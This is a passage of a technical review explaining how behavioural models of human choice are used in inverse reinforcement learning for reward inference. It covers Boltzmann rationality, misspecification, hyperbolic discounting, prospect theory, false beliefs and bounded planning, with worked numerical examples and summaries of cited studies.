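# Using behavioural psychology and machine learning to model human choice for reward inference

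## Why does inferring what people want require a model of how they choose?

Reward inference is the attempt to work out what a person wants from what they do. The evidence may be a driver's route through a city, a shopper's purchases, or a rater's choice of the better of two answers. The result is a reward function, which represents the person's wants by assigning a number to each state, action or outcome. When the evidence consists of sequences of actions, researchers call the task inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). IRL reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward function and searches for behaviour that maximises reward.

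Economists have worked on the same problem for longer. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) surveyed IRL and its counterpart in econometrics and found that the two fields had arrived at nearly the same equations despite their separate origins. In one of their examples, a team estimated the route preferences of Google Maps users from 110 million trips and used the estimate to recommend better routes. In another, a team estimated what Danish households want from their cars, under one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and then computed how the same households would behave under tax rates that Denmark had never tried. Data on past behaviour isn't enough to predict this, because the households were choosing under the old tax. The prediction requires first separating what the households want from the circumstances in which they chose.

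*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) distinguishes two uses of IRL. One is to make a machine imitate a demonstrator, for which any reward function that helps the imitation is good enough. The other is to learn what the demonstrator wanted, which requires the true reward function or something close to it. This second use is much harder because nobody observes wants directly. Inferring a want from a choice always requires some assumption about how the person's wants lead to their choices.

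*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit, and regrets each cigarette. A program that assumes people do what they most want would infer that this person values smoking. It might predict the person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what they value.

### Rewards, policies and discounting

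Most work on IRL describes a person's situation as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the person got there. For a commuter, the states might be road junctions, the actions might be turns, and the rewards might be a small penalty for each minute of driving and a large bonus for arriving.

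A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. It describes behaviour completely, so anyone who knows the commuter's policy knows how often the commuter turns left at every junction. Using a fixed policy assumes that the person's habits have settled. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier attempts to allow for human error all assumed the person's policy was constant over time, which is false of a person who is still learning the task.

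The discount factor, usually written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. A reward of 10 that is three steps away counts for 10 × γ³ now, which is 7.29 if γ is 0.9 and 1.25 if γ is 0.5. The total value of a course of action is the sum of its discounted rewards.

Most of the mathematics uses one more quantity, the Q-value. Q(s, a) is the reward the person can expect from taking action a in state s, plus γ times the value of the next state. If the person acts perfectly from then on, this is the optimal Q-value. The best action in any state is the one with the highest optimal Q-value.

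### The three standard behavioural models

A behavioural model is a function f that maps a reward function R to the policy f(R) that a person with that reward is assumed to follow. Anything that affects how wants turn into actions is part of f, including the discount factor and what the person expects each action to lead to. IRL inverts f by finding an R for which f(R) matches the observed policy. According to Skalse and Abate, most IRL algorithms use one of three versions of f.

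The oldest model of choice is optimality, in which the person only takes actions with the highest Q-value. It is simple but brittle, because a single wrong turning has probability zero under the model, and no reward function that favours the usual route can explain that turning.

Boltzmann rationality softens this. The person may take any action, but takes better ones more often:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b))

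Here Q is the optimal Q-value, the sum in the denominator runs over all available actions b, and β (beta) is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the policy approaches optimality. Between two options that differ in value by one unit, a person with β = 1 picks the better one about 73 percent of the time, and a person with β = 5 picks it more than 99 percent of the time. The same formula is standard for training language models on human comparisons. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that developers usually treat β in this training as one fixed number for the overall noisiness of the feedback.

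In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) traces one justification for the exponential in the Boltzmann choice rule to the psychologist Duncan Luce. The premise is that how often someone picks *a* relative to *b* depends only on the gap in value between them, and not on what else is on offer. With three options, the ratio for *a* over *b* times the ratio for *b* over *c* must equal the ratio for *a* over *c*. Adding two gaps must therefore multiply two ratios, and the only increasing functions that turn sums into products are exponentials. (With only two options, the condition is trivial and does not require an exponential.) The premise fails when some options are near-copies of each other. Pitis gives the case of eleven candidate answers of equal quality, ten of them paraphrases of one another. The formula puts about 91 percent of the choices on the paraphrases because it counts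 ten wordings of one idea as ten separate options.

The third model, maximum causal entropy, changes the person's goal instead of adding errors to how they pursue it. The person maximises discounted reward plus a bonus at each step, equal to α times the entropy of the policy. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads probability over the available actions. The resulting choice rule has the same exponential form as Boltzmann rationality, with 1/α in place of β, but the Q-values are different. For example, a junction with two onward roads each worth 5 is worth 5 under Boltzmann rationality, but 5 + ln 2, or about 5.69, under maximum causal entropy with α = 1, because having two good roads is better than having one. Skalse and Abate offer a rough psychological interpretation, in which people with limited planning ability avoid plans that a small mistake would ruin. Such people may take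 a direct train over a slightly faster journey with tight connections.

These formulas specify how random behaviour is, but not why. Rawat and Rust point out that early Bayesian work on IRL treated the randomness as error in optimising. Econometricians attribute it to reasons that the person knows but the observer doesn't, and under standard assumptions their model yields exactly the same choice probabilities as maximum causal entropy. The difference matters when inferring what the person wants. A commuter who takes the slow road one day in ten may be making a mistake or may be visiting a friend, and we can't tell which from how well the model fits the data.

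All three models treat behaviour as optimal, with or without noise, but people's departures from optimality are more regular than noise. Evans and colleagues list persistent false beliefs, poor planning and inconsistency over time among these departures. They expect mistaken conclusions about preferences if the noise term has to absorb a systematic bias. For example, a person who keeps missing a favourite option because of a bias will look like someone who does not like it.

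### Misspecification and partial identifiability

A behavioural model is misspecified when it differs from how people really choose. Let f be the assumed model, which maps a reward function to a policy, and let g be the true mapping from a person's wants to their behaviour. The observer sees the policy g(R*), where R* is the person's true reward function, and looks for a reward function R such that f(R) = g(R*). If f and g differ, the search may end at a reward function that reproduces the behaviour perfectly but is not R*.

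Assuming that smokers endorse smoking is an error in the model of how people choose. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) distinguishes this kind of error from statistical misspecification, where the decision model may be right but the functions that the analyst fits are too rigid to represent the policy or the Q-values. A better fitting method, such as a larger neural network, may help with that rigidity, but it will not correct the false assumption about smokers.

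Partial identifiability is a separate difficulty, and it arises even when f is exactly right. Several reward functions can lead to the same behaviour, so we cannot tell from that behaviour which one a person has. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that every policy is optimal for a reward function that is zero everywhere. If we assume that people choose optimally, then no behaviour can rule out that they care about nothing. More data on the same behaviour would not remove the ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, ran a numerical test in which they assumed full knowledge of both the policy and the environment, and one policy was still not enough to determine the reward that had produced it.

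Partial identifiability and misspecification call for different remedies. Under partial identifiability, the true reward function is still among the candidates, and the observer can rule out others by watching the person in other environments or by fixing some of the rewards in advance. Misspecification may exclude the true reward function from the candidates, and more observations of the same kind will not restore it.

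### A near item and a far item

A small calculation shows how much can depend on one part of the behavioural model. A person chooses between a near item, which is worth 3 and available now, and a far item, which arrives after three steps. The observer knows what the near item is worth to the person, but knows only that the far item is worth either 4 or 10, and initially considers these equally likely. The person chooses by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 and takes the near item.

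To update by Bayes' rule, the observer multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observed choice under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. The behavioural model gives the probability of the choice under each hypothesis.

An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 multiplies the far item's value by 0.729 for three steps of delay, which gives 2.92 if the item is worth 4 and 7.29 if it is worth 10. Under this model, the person takes the near item 52 percent of the time in the first case, where the options are nearly equal in value, and 1.4 percent of the time in the second. If the person chooses the near item, the observer therefore puts the probability that the far item is worth only 4 at 0.521 / (0.521 + 0.014), or about 97 percent.

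If the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.5, the far item's discounted value is either 0.5 or 1.25, both well below the near item's 3. The person would probably choose the near item in either case, so observing that choice raises the probability of the lower value only from 50 to 52 percent.

| Assumed discount factor | Chance of a near choice if the far item is worth 4 | Chance of a near choice if it is worth 10 | Probability that it is worth 4, after one near choice | The same, after five near choices |
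|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 52.1% | 1.4% | 97% | over 99.9999% |
| 0.5 | 92.4% | 85.2% | 52% | 60% |

From the same behaviour and the same prior, the observer who assumes 0.9 has become nearly certain, while the observer who assumes 0.5 has barely changed their belief. Five near choices in a row widen the gap, because each choice multiplies the first observer's odds by about 38 and the second's by about 1.08.

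Suppose the person really is short-sighted, with a discount factor of 0.5, and the far item is worth 10. They take the near item about 85 percent of the time, so five near choices in a row happen about 45 percent of the time. After such a run, the observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 holds odds of roughly 85 million to one in favour of the wrong answer. An occasional far choice hardly helps, since it only halves those odds, while each near choice multiplies them by 38. The observer with the correct discount factor also favours the wrong answer after the run, but with only 60 percent probability, and more data will correct this. On average, it takes about a hundred choices for the odds to reach twenty to one in favour of the true value.

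In general, more data can make Bayesian inference less accurate when the model is wrong. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, explains that the effect of a badly chosen prior fades as observations accumulate, but the effect of a misspecified model generally does not. Probability concentrates on the hypothesis whose predictions are closest to the real process, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, even if that hypothesis is false. Here the real rate of near choices is 85 percent, but the observer who assumes 0.9 has only hypotheses that predict 52 percent or 1.4 percent, so probability concentrates on the one that predicts 52 percent. *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (2024) gives a simpler example with a coin, where the only hypotheses are a 30 percent and a 60 percent chance of heads and neither is true. The averaged estimate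 is close to the truth after a few tosses but moves away from it, towards 60 percent, after many.

With only two candidate values for the far item, the observer would eventually notice a bad fit, because the person takes the near item 85 percent of the time and the model predicts 52 percent. But if the far item can have any value, the observer who assumes 0.9 finds a perfect fit at about 1.7, an estimate that is off by a factor of nearly six. The error shows only when circumstances change. If the far item is moved to one step away, the real person takes it 88 percent of the time, while the fitted model predicts 19 percent.

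In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved that, under maximum causal entropy in the setting they studied, if the discount factor is wrong, either no reward function recovers the person's policy or one does but may not be the true one. They also note that inverse reinforcement learning researchers often choose the discount factor beforehand, using knowledge of the domain. In *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) describe this choice as often somewhat arbitrary.

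Even with the right discount factor, the example works only because the observer knows what the near item is worth. Without that knowledge, the rewards are only partially identifiable. With γ at 0.5, values of 3 for the near item and 10 for the far item produce the same choices as values of 4 and 18, because the extra 8 on the far item is discounted to 1 over three steps, which cancels the extra 1 on the near item. For this reason, economists often fix the reward of one action in each state. Rawat and Rust call this assumption "far from innocuous", since fixing that reward at the wrong value yields wrong rewards even when the model fits perfectly.

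Some errors in the model do far less damage than others, so it matters where the model is wrong as well as how wrong it is. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, under maximum causal entropy, an error in β alone only changes the scale of the inferred rewards. If an observer assumes β = 1 for a person whose β is 2, every inferred reward will be doubled, provided that nothing has fixed the scale in advance. The best course of action stays the same.

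Researchers can make the behavioural model more accurate in two broad ways. They can build in findings from behavioural psychology, such as how people discount delayed rewards, or they can use machine learning to estimate the model from data on human behaviour. The first approach needs more work, as Rawat and Rust still find relatively little research on inferring the rewards of people who optimise imperfectly. Skalse and Abate (2024) expect both approaches to reduce misspecification, but they conclude that a behavioural model free of all misspecification will never be realistic, "except possibly in very narrow domains", because a complete account of how human wants become human behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science.

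## How are findings about delay, risk and false belief written into the model?

To use a finding from psychology in reward inference, researchers must turn it into a rule that gives the probability of each action. One way to do this is to alter the Bellman update, the standard calculation of how good each state is for someone who plans ahead:

V(s) ← max_a Σ_s' P(s' | s, a) × [ r(s, a, s') + γ V(s') ]

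V(s) is the value of state s, and P(s' | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s'. The sum is the Q-value of action a, computed from the current values of the next states. The update sets the value of s to the highest Q-value. A program can start from any guess about the values and repeat the update until the values stop changing, at which point they are those of a perfect planner.

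### Changing one term at a time

Each term of the update describes something that a real person, unlike a perfect planner, may get wrong. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) changed the terms one at a time to produce a catalogue of biases, then tested reward inference on simulated people with those biases.

| Term changed | Bias | New form | Effect of the parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
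| Maximum over actions | Noisy choice | Average of the actions' values, weighted by exp(β × value) | β = 0 gives random choice; a large β approaches the maximum |
| Transition probabilities | Illusion of control | P(s')^n, rescaled to sum to one | n = 1 is accurate; a large n makes the likeliest outcome seem certain |
| Transition probabilities | Optimism or pessimism | P(s') × exp(ω [r + γV(s')]), rescaled to sum to one | ω = 0 is accurate; positive ω is optimism, negative ω pessimism |
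| Reward | Loss aversion | A gain of x counts as log(1 + x), a loss of x as −c log(1 + x) | A larger c gives losses more weight |
| Sum of reward and future value | Neglect of duration | The larger of r and (1 − α) r + α V(s') | α = 0 counts only the immediate reward; α = 1 counts only the best single moment |
| Discount factor | Short-sightedness | A smaller γ | γ = 0 counts only the immediate reward |
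| Discounting as a whole | Hyperbolic discounting | (r + V(s')) / (1 + k V(s')) | k = 0 means no discounting |

The illusion of control exaggerates differences between probabilities. If an action succeeds 70 percent of the time, a person with n = 2 behaves as if it succeeded 84 percent of the time, because 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) is about 0.84. Optimism shifts probability towards outcomes the person wants. With ω = 1, an even chance of gaining 2 or nothing feels like an 88 percent chance of the gain, so the person would pay 1.5 for the gamble. An observer who assumes that the person's beliefs are accurate would conclude that the person values the prize at 3 or more.

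Loss aversion can be modelled by changing the reward term, but Chan and colleagues note that this is equivalent to solving the same decision problem with a different reward function. A loss-averse person therefore behaves exactly like an unbiased person with the altered reward function, so observing their behaviour can't tell us which is which. Someone has to decide whether the person overreacts to losses or really does mind them more, which depends partly on what counts as a mistake.

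### Delay

People discount delayed rewards steeply at first and less steeply as the delay grows. Hyperbolic discounting expresses this by multiplying a reward at delay d by 1/(1 + kd), where k measures impatience. With k = 1, a reward loses half its value over the first step of delay but only 9 percent of what remains over the tenth step.

This changing rate can reverse a person's preferences. Suppose that k = 1 and the person can have 5 now or 10 in three steps. The delayed reward is worth 10/4, or 2.5, so the person takes the 5. If both rewards move five steps further away, the smaller is worth 5/6, or 0.83, and the larger 10/9, or 1.11, so the person now prefers to wait for the 10. Five steps later, they will change their mind and take the 5. An exponential discounter never does this, because five extra steps multiply both values by γ⁵, which leaves their order unchanged.

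Unlike this formula, the hyperbolic update in the catalogue cannot reproduce the reversal. Chan and colleagues took the update from earlier work because it fits the step-by-step form of the Bellman update. Applying it repeatedly to a single reward R that is d steps away gives R/(1 + kdR), which equals 1/(1/R + kd). Each extra step of delay adds k to the denominator whatever the size of the reward, so the order of two rewards never changes as both move further away. The update does make people impatient, and more so about large rewards. No rule that computes today's value from tomorrow's value in the same way every day can reproduce the reversal, because under such a rule people rank tomorrow's options today just as they will tomorrow.

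To represent reversals, a model must track how far each reward is from the moment of planning. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) similarly points out that an earlier attempt to add hyperbolic discounting to reinforcement learning overlooked that, under such discounting, the right action depends on how much time has passed. A method that accounts for elapsed time learned faster and earned higher returns. That work trains artificial agents to maximise a known reward, so it doesn't test whether the same correction improves reward inference.

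Someone whose preferences will reverse may or may not anticipate it. Skalse and Abate (2025) give the example of a gym in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefits of exercise have a reward of 30 one step later. Going home is always worth 0. With k = 1, the plan to buy a membership and exercise is at first worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it is better than going home. Once the person has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

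A *resolute* person keeps to the original plan and exercises. A *naive* person buys the membership, expecting to use it, and then goes home. A *sophisticated* person foresees this and never buys the membership. All three have the same reward and discount functions, and they would behave identically under exponential discounting. Skalse and Abate leave open which of the three best describes real people.

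An observer who assumes exponential discounting will misread two of them. An exponential discounter who has a membership goes home only if exercise isn't worth the effort, and would then have bought the membership only if buying it was no worse than going home. The observer will therefore conclude that the naive person doesn't mind paying for memberships, when each one costs them 1. The observer will also underestimate how much the sophisticated person values fitness. If the observer knows the two costs and assumes γ = 0.9, they will infer from the person's staying away that the benefits of exercise are worth at most about 19, when the true value is 30.

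Evans and colleagues built naive and sophisticated planning into an inference program. In their model, the value of an action a at delay d is:

EU(s, d, a) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + the expected value of what follows, at delay d + 1

U is the reward, and the person chooses by the Boltzmann formula. The two types of planner differ only in how they predict their own later choices. The naive planner assumes that their future self will still count delay from the present, and so will choose at delay d + 1. The sophisticated planner correctly predicts that their future self will start counting again from zero.

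The test case is a person walking through a small town to find lunch. Alice takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian café, but it passes a donut shop and she goes in. Beth, who has similar tastes, takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so the model can represent food that is tempting at close range and disappointing afterwards. The program tests many combinations of the person's rewards, beliefs, planning type, impatience and noise, and uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each is given the route.

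From Alice's route, the program infers that she is either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the donuts, because she set out for it, but not by enough to resist the donut shop. In another case, the program is given three trips by the same person, two to the donut shop and one to the café by the long route. It infers a 59 percent probability that the person prefers the café. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts and has to treat the long walk as noise.

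Evans and colleagues then asked people to make the same inferences. The 120 participants who already knew that the walker liked the café and had accurate beliefs gave the highest ratings to explanations based on giving in to temptation or avoiding it. Other participants, who wrote their own explanations without this background, mentioned temptation less often than plain preferences or false beliefs, such as the walker not knowing that a nearer donut shop was open. The program ranked the explanations similarly, because the temptation explanation works only for a narrow range of rewards. For the three lunches, 54 percent of 50 participants thought that the walker preferred the café, close to the program's 59 percent.

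The 54 percent has a margin of error of 7 points, so it does not show that most people would draw this conclusion. The whole comparison also uses human judgement as its standard. Agreement shows that the program's inferences about others are roughly like people's, but the walkers were invented, so they had no real wants against which to check those inferences. The authors list finding a better standard as a priority.

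An observer who knows exactly how someone discounts may still be unable to infer what they want. Skalse and Abate modelled people who choose by a Boltzmann formula based on naive or sophisticated planning. They proved that two reward functions produce the same behaviour exactly when, in each state, the differences between the actions' Q-values are the same under both. This is also true of exponential discounters, but the ambiguity is a bigger problem when the observer wants to use the inferred reward with a different discount function.

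For example, suppose a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 chooses between a near item, available now, and a far item, available in three steps. If the items are worth 3 and 10, the near item's discounted value is higher by 3 − 10/4 = 0.5. If they are worth 0.6 and 0.4, it is higher by 0.6 − 0.4/4, which is also 0.5, so the person behaves identically in both cases. Suppose an assistant plans on the person's behalf but more patiently than they would, using exponential discounting with γ = 0.9. It should choose the far item in the first case, where that item is worth 7.29 against 3, and the near item in the second, where the far item is worth only 0.29 against 0.6. The assistant cannot tell from the observed choices which case it is in.

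Skalse and Abate proved that this problem arises in nearly every environment where tasks eventually end. For any reward function, there is another that leads to the same observed behaviour but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting. The only exceptions are environments where the person's choices make almost no difference and values of γ that equal the person's own discount for the first step. Watching the person in another environment might help. With the far item in the example only one step away, the person would usually take it if it were worth 10 (5 against 3), but would more often take the near item if the far one were worth 0.4 (0.2 against 0.6).

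### Risk

The standard models also assume that people value a gamble at the average of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, replaces both the outcomes and the probabilities with distorted versions. The outcomes are gains and losses relative to a reference point, such as what the person has now, rather than final amounts of wealth. For a gain or loss x and a probability p, Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated:

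v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g), with g = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses

The value function v makes a loss weigh 2.25 times as much as an equal gain, and its exponent makes each further dollar count slightly less than the one before. The weighting function w gives a 1 percent chance of a gain a weight of about 5.5 percent and a 99 percent chance a weight of 91 percent. The value of a gamble with one possible gain and one possible loss is the sum of their weighted values. When there are several possible gains, the weight of each is w of the probability of doing at least as well, minus w of the probability of doing better.

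These numbers are medians from 25 graduate students, who made many choices between gambles and sure amounts of money. The typical student valued a 1 percent chance of $200 at $10, five times its average payoff. But the students were not very consistent. When they valued the same gambles in separate sessions, the correlation between their answers averaged only 0.55. Tversky and Kahneman recommend the weighting curve for probabilities between 5 and 95 percent and warn that people may greatly overweight smaller ones or ignore them. The 5.5 percent figure is therefore an extrapolation to the small probabilities that matter most for rare accidents.

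The students typically accepted an even chance of losing $100 only if they stood to win at least $202. Suppose one of them turns down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $150. An observer who assumes that people are risk-neutral, and so choose by the average payoff, must conclude that losing $100 is worse for this person than winning $150 is good. That may be a fair description of this bet, but it doesn't describe how much the person values money in general. When a gamble could end in a loss, the students typically wanted $62 more on the winning side to accept a $30 worse result on the losing side. When the experimenters added $70 to every outcome, so that nobody could lose anything, the students wanted only $29 more for the same $30 reduction. A model that uses prospect theory must therefore specify the person's reference point, the level from which gains and losses are measured, and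 Tversky and Kahneman say that no formal theory exists of how people arrive at one.

The mistake can be larger when the bad outcome is rare. Suppose an observer wants to know, in dollars, how much a person would mind a scrape on their car. The person declines an offer that has a 99 percent chance of gaining them $10 and a 1 percent chance of scraping the car. A risk-neutral person would decline only if the scrape were as bad as losing more than $990, because 0.99 × 10 / 0.01 = 990. A person with the median estimates above would decline if it were as bad as losing about $140. An observer who assumes the person is risk-neutral might therefore spend hundreds of dollars to prevent a scrape that the owner minds only as much as losing $150.

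Prospect theory specifies the shape of the distortion in advance. Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, instead infer each person's attitude to risk from a broad family called coherent risk measures. A person with such an attitude behaves as if they had a set of probability distributions in mind and prepared for the one with the highest expected cost:

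ρ(Z) = the maximum of E_q[Z] over all distributions q in the set

Here Z is the uncertain cost, and E_q[Z] is its average if q is the true distribution. If the set contains only the real distribution, the person is risk-neutral. If it contains every possible distribution, they prepare for the worst outcome, however unlikely it is. Sets between these extremes can also represent a dislike of unknown probabilities. For example, people tend to prefer betting on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls to betting on one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour wins. No assignment of rewards to the two colours can explain this preference.

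Ten people tested the method in a driving simulator, where they had to follow an erratic car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds the leading car carried on as before, accelerated or braked, each with probability 0.3, or changed lanes, with probability 0.1. The program learned each driver's cost function and attitude to risk from one minute of driving and predicted the next minute. For a very cautious driver, who stayed about six car lengths behind, its errors were 22 percent smaller for distance and 23 percent smaller for relative speed than those of a risk-neutral model. For a driver who seemed close to risk-neutral, its errors were 2.6 percent smaller for distance and very slightly larger for relative speed.

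The choice of risk model also affected what the program inferred about the drivers' wants. Singh and colleagues report the weights that each model gave to four of the goals, such as staying close and driving smoothly. For the cautious driver, the weights hardly differed between the two models, so almost all of the improvement came from modelling the driver's attitude to risk. For another driver, the weight on not falling too far behind was 0.64 under the risk-sensitive model and 0.23 under the risk-neutral one. The risk-sensitive model's better predictions are some reason to trust its figure, but this driver's true weights are unknown, and the experiment measured only how well each model predicted driving.

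Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied prospect theory to robots that learn from people's comparisons. In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, they studied a robot that moves among pedestrians, where collisions are rare but serious. They fitted the same kind of comparison data with prospect theory and with expected utility, which averages outcomes by their true probabilities. When the preferences came from risk-sensitive users, the reward functions learned with prospect theory led to considerably better decisions. The experiments are preliminary, and risk-sensitive users are the case that should favour prospect theory most.

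### False beliefs

The cautious driver in the simulator acted as if the leading car had a 50 to 85 percent chance of braking at each decision, when the real chance was 30 percent. The experimenters had not told the drivers the probabilities. This driver may have been guarding against the worst case, or may have overestimated how often the car braked. The behaviour is much the same either way, but better information would change it only if the driver had overestimated.

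People can be wrong about the present state of the world, like a walker who heads for a noodle shop without knowing it has closed. They can also be wrong about its dynamics, meaning what their actions will lead to. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) models the second kind of error by treating a person's apparently poor actions as nearly optimal given what that person believes the actions will do. For example, a tennis player who keeps hitting the net may have the right goal and reason well but underestimate how quickly the ball drops.

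Their model uses maximum causal entropy with α = 1, where the Q-values come from the equation:

Q(s, a) = Σ_s' T(s' | s, a) × [ R(s, a, s') + γ V(s') ]

V(s') is the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q) over the actions available in the next state. T contains the transition probabilities that the person believes in, whereas ordinary IRL uses the real ones to infer the reward R. The method has two stages. In the first, people perform tasks whose goals the experimenter has set, so R is known and the program estimates the beliefs T that make their actions most probable. In the second, people pursue goals that the program isn't given, and it infers R using the T from the first stage.

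The first stage needs known-reward data, meaning behaviour on tasks that set the person's goal. Without it, beliefs and wants are very hard to separate. Someone who presses the left button while the target is on the right may want to go left, or may think the button moves them right. Reddy and colleagues found that learning the beliefs without known rewards was usually too difficult in practice.

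Knowing the rewards is still not enough to infer people's beliefs if there is only one task. When the data show people aiming at a single target, any action can be explained by a belief that it leads straight there. Using many tasks prevents this, because the same beliefs must then explain attempts to reach different places. Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting the beliefs to outcomes that some action could produce from the same state. This usually helped when the person's confusion was the same everywhere, but had mixed effects when it varied from place to place.

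One test of reward inference used simulated people on a grid of 49 squares. Each simulated person was wrong about what the four direction buttons did, so a button they believed would move them left might move them down. Standard IRL, which assumes that people know what the buttons do, failed to infer what they wanted. The same algorithm recovered accurate rewards once it used the beliefs about the buttons learned in the first stage. A method that estimated rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method. False belief was the only systematic error in these simulations, and its form was specified to the program in advance.

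In the experiment with real people, twelve participants played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. From their play, the program inferred that they acted as if the game ran more slowly than it did. It then worked out where they expected each action to take the craft and replaced it with the action that would actually come closest to that result. With this help they landed successfully much more often. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

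This is good evidence that the inferred beliefs were useful, but weaker evidence that they were accurate, because the help also reduced the craft's average speed by 30 percent, which might make the game easier whatever the player believes. The experiment did not try to infer what the players wanted, since the game set their goal. The evidence that learning people's false beliefs makes it easier to infer what they want therefore still comes from the simulated button-pressers.

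The method also assumes that the person's beliefs don't change. This is reasonable for someone who has practised and still finds the controls unintuitive, but not for someone who is still learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* studies that case.

A person may also have false beliefs about the machine trying to learn from them. Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, point out that people often express what they want by giving feedback on a robot's behaviour, which depends on what they think the robot can do. Someone who wrongly believes that a robot can climb stairs may give it a low rating for taking the lift. If the robot assumes that the person understands its abilities, it may infer that they dislike lifts.

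## How are limits on planning and attention written into the model?

A person may know what they want and understand their situation but still choose badly, because finding the best course of action takes more thought than they can give it. Theories of bounded rationality attribute such errors to limits on computation. For example, people may look only a few steps ahead or plan without considering all the information available to them. To use such a theory in reward inference, researchers replace the perfect planner in the behavioural model with one that stops planning early or uses only some of that information.

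One derivation of Boltzmann rationality assumes limited effort. In *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a person starts out indifferent between the available actions and has a fixed amount of energy for finding out which ones give high reward. Their best policy is a Boltzmann policy, where β represents the amount of energy. But Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, object that the Boltzmann formula depends only on each action's true value, not on how hard that value is to work out. In their example, a person in a maze with two goals heads for the one they prefer when the path to it is easy to find, and settles for the other when that path is just as short but harder to find. The formula treats these as the same decision, so no value of β can explain the switch. An observer using it might conclude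 that the person's preference had changed.

Jacob and colleagues instead model the person as running a search that stops after b steps, where b is the person's budget:

P(a | s) = Σ_b P(b) × π_b(a | s; R)

Here π_b is the policy that results from searching for b steps with reward function R. The program estimates the rewards and the distribution of budgets together. This takes little extra computation, because a 20-step search also computes the results for every smaller budget.

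In a test on simulated maze-walkers with budgets between 1 and 20 steps, this model's top prediction matched the next move 44 percent of the time, against 20 percent for a Boltzmann model. It recovered the budgets almost perfectly, whereas the fitted values of β hardly differed between walkers who searched one step ahead and those who searched twenty. The test was easy because the walkers followed the same model that was then fitted to them, yet more than half of the predictions were wrong. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to errors in the inferred rewards, although the walkers also chose partly at random. When real people described colours to a partner or played chess, the method matched or outperformed Boltzmann models, and the inferred budgets rose with skill.

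### A cut-off and a discount factor

A short planning horizon and a low discount factor can look alike, since both make distant rewards count for less. But a horizon cuts off rewards after a fixed number of steps, while discounting shrinks their weight gradually. For someone who looks three steps ahead, counting the present step as the first, rewards at delays of 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps have weights of 1, 1, 1 and 0. With a discount factor of 0.5, the weights are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) prove in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* that no discount factor can reproduce a cut-off, because the powers of a positive number never reach zero.

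Whether a model assumes discounting or a limited planning horizon affects what an observer can conclude from a choice. Suppose someone takes an item worth 3 now over a far item that arrives in four steps. If they choose optimally with a discount factor of 0.5 per step, the far item counts for a sixteenth of its value, so it is worth at most 48 to them. If they look only three steps ahead, they would ignore the far item whatever its value, so the choice is no evidence of what it is worth to them. An observer who assumes discounting in this second case will infer an upper limit of 48 that the choice does not support.

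A cut-off can also reverse a person's preferences, but it makes them more patient as rewards approach, whereas hyperbolic discounting makes them less patient. Suppose the same three-step planner must choose between a reward of 5 in two steps and a reward of 10 in four. Only the 5 is within three steps, so they choose it. Two steps later, the 5 is available at once and the 10 is two steps away, so the planner considers both and prefers to wait for the 10.

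People's choices can still reveal what they want when they plan only a short way ahead. In one example from Chan and colleagues, a driver with a short planning horizon merges or stays in lane depending on how much they care about speed.

### One reward, several depths

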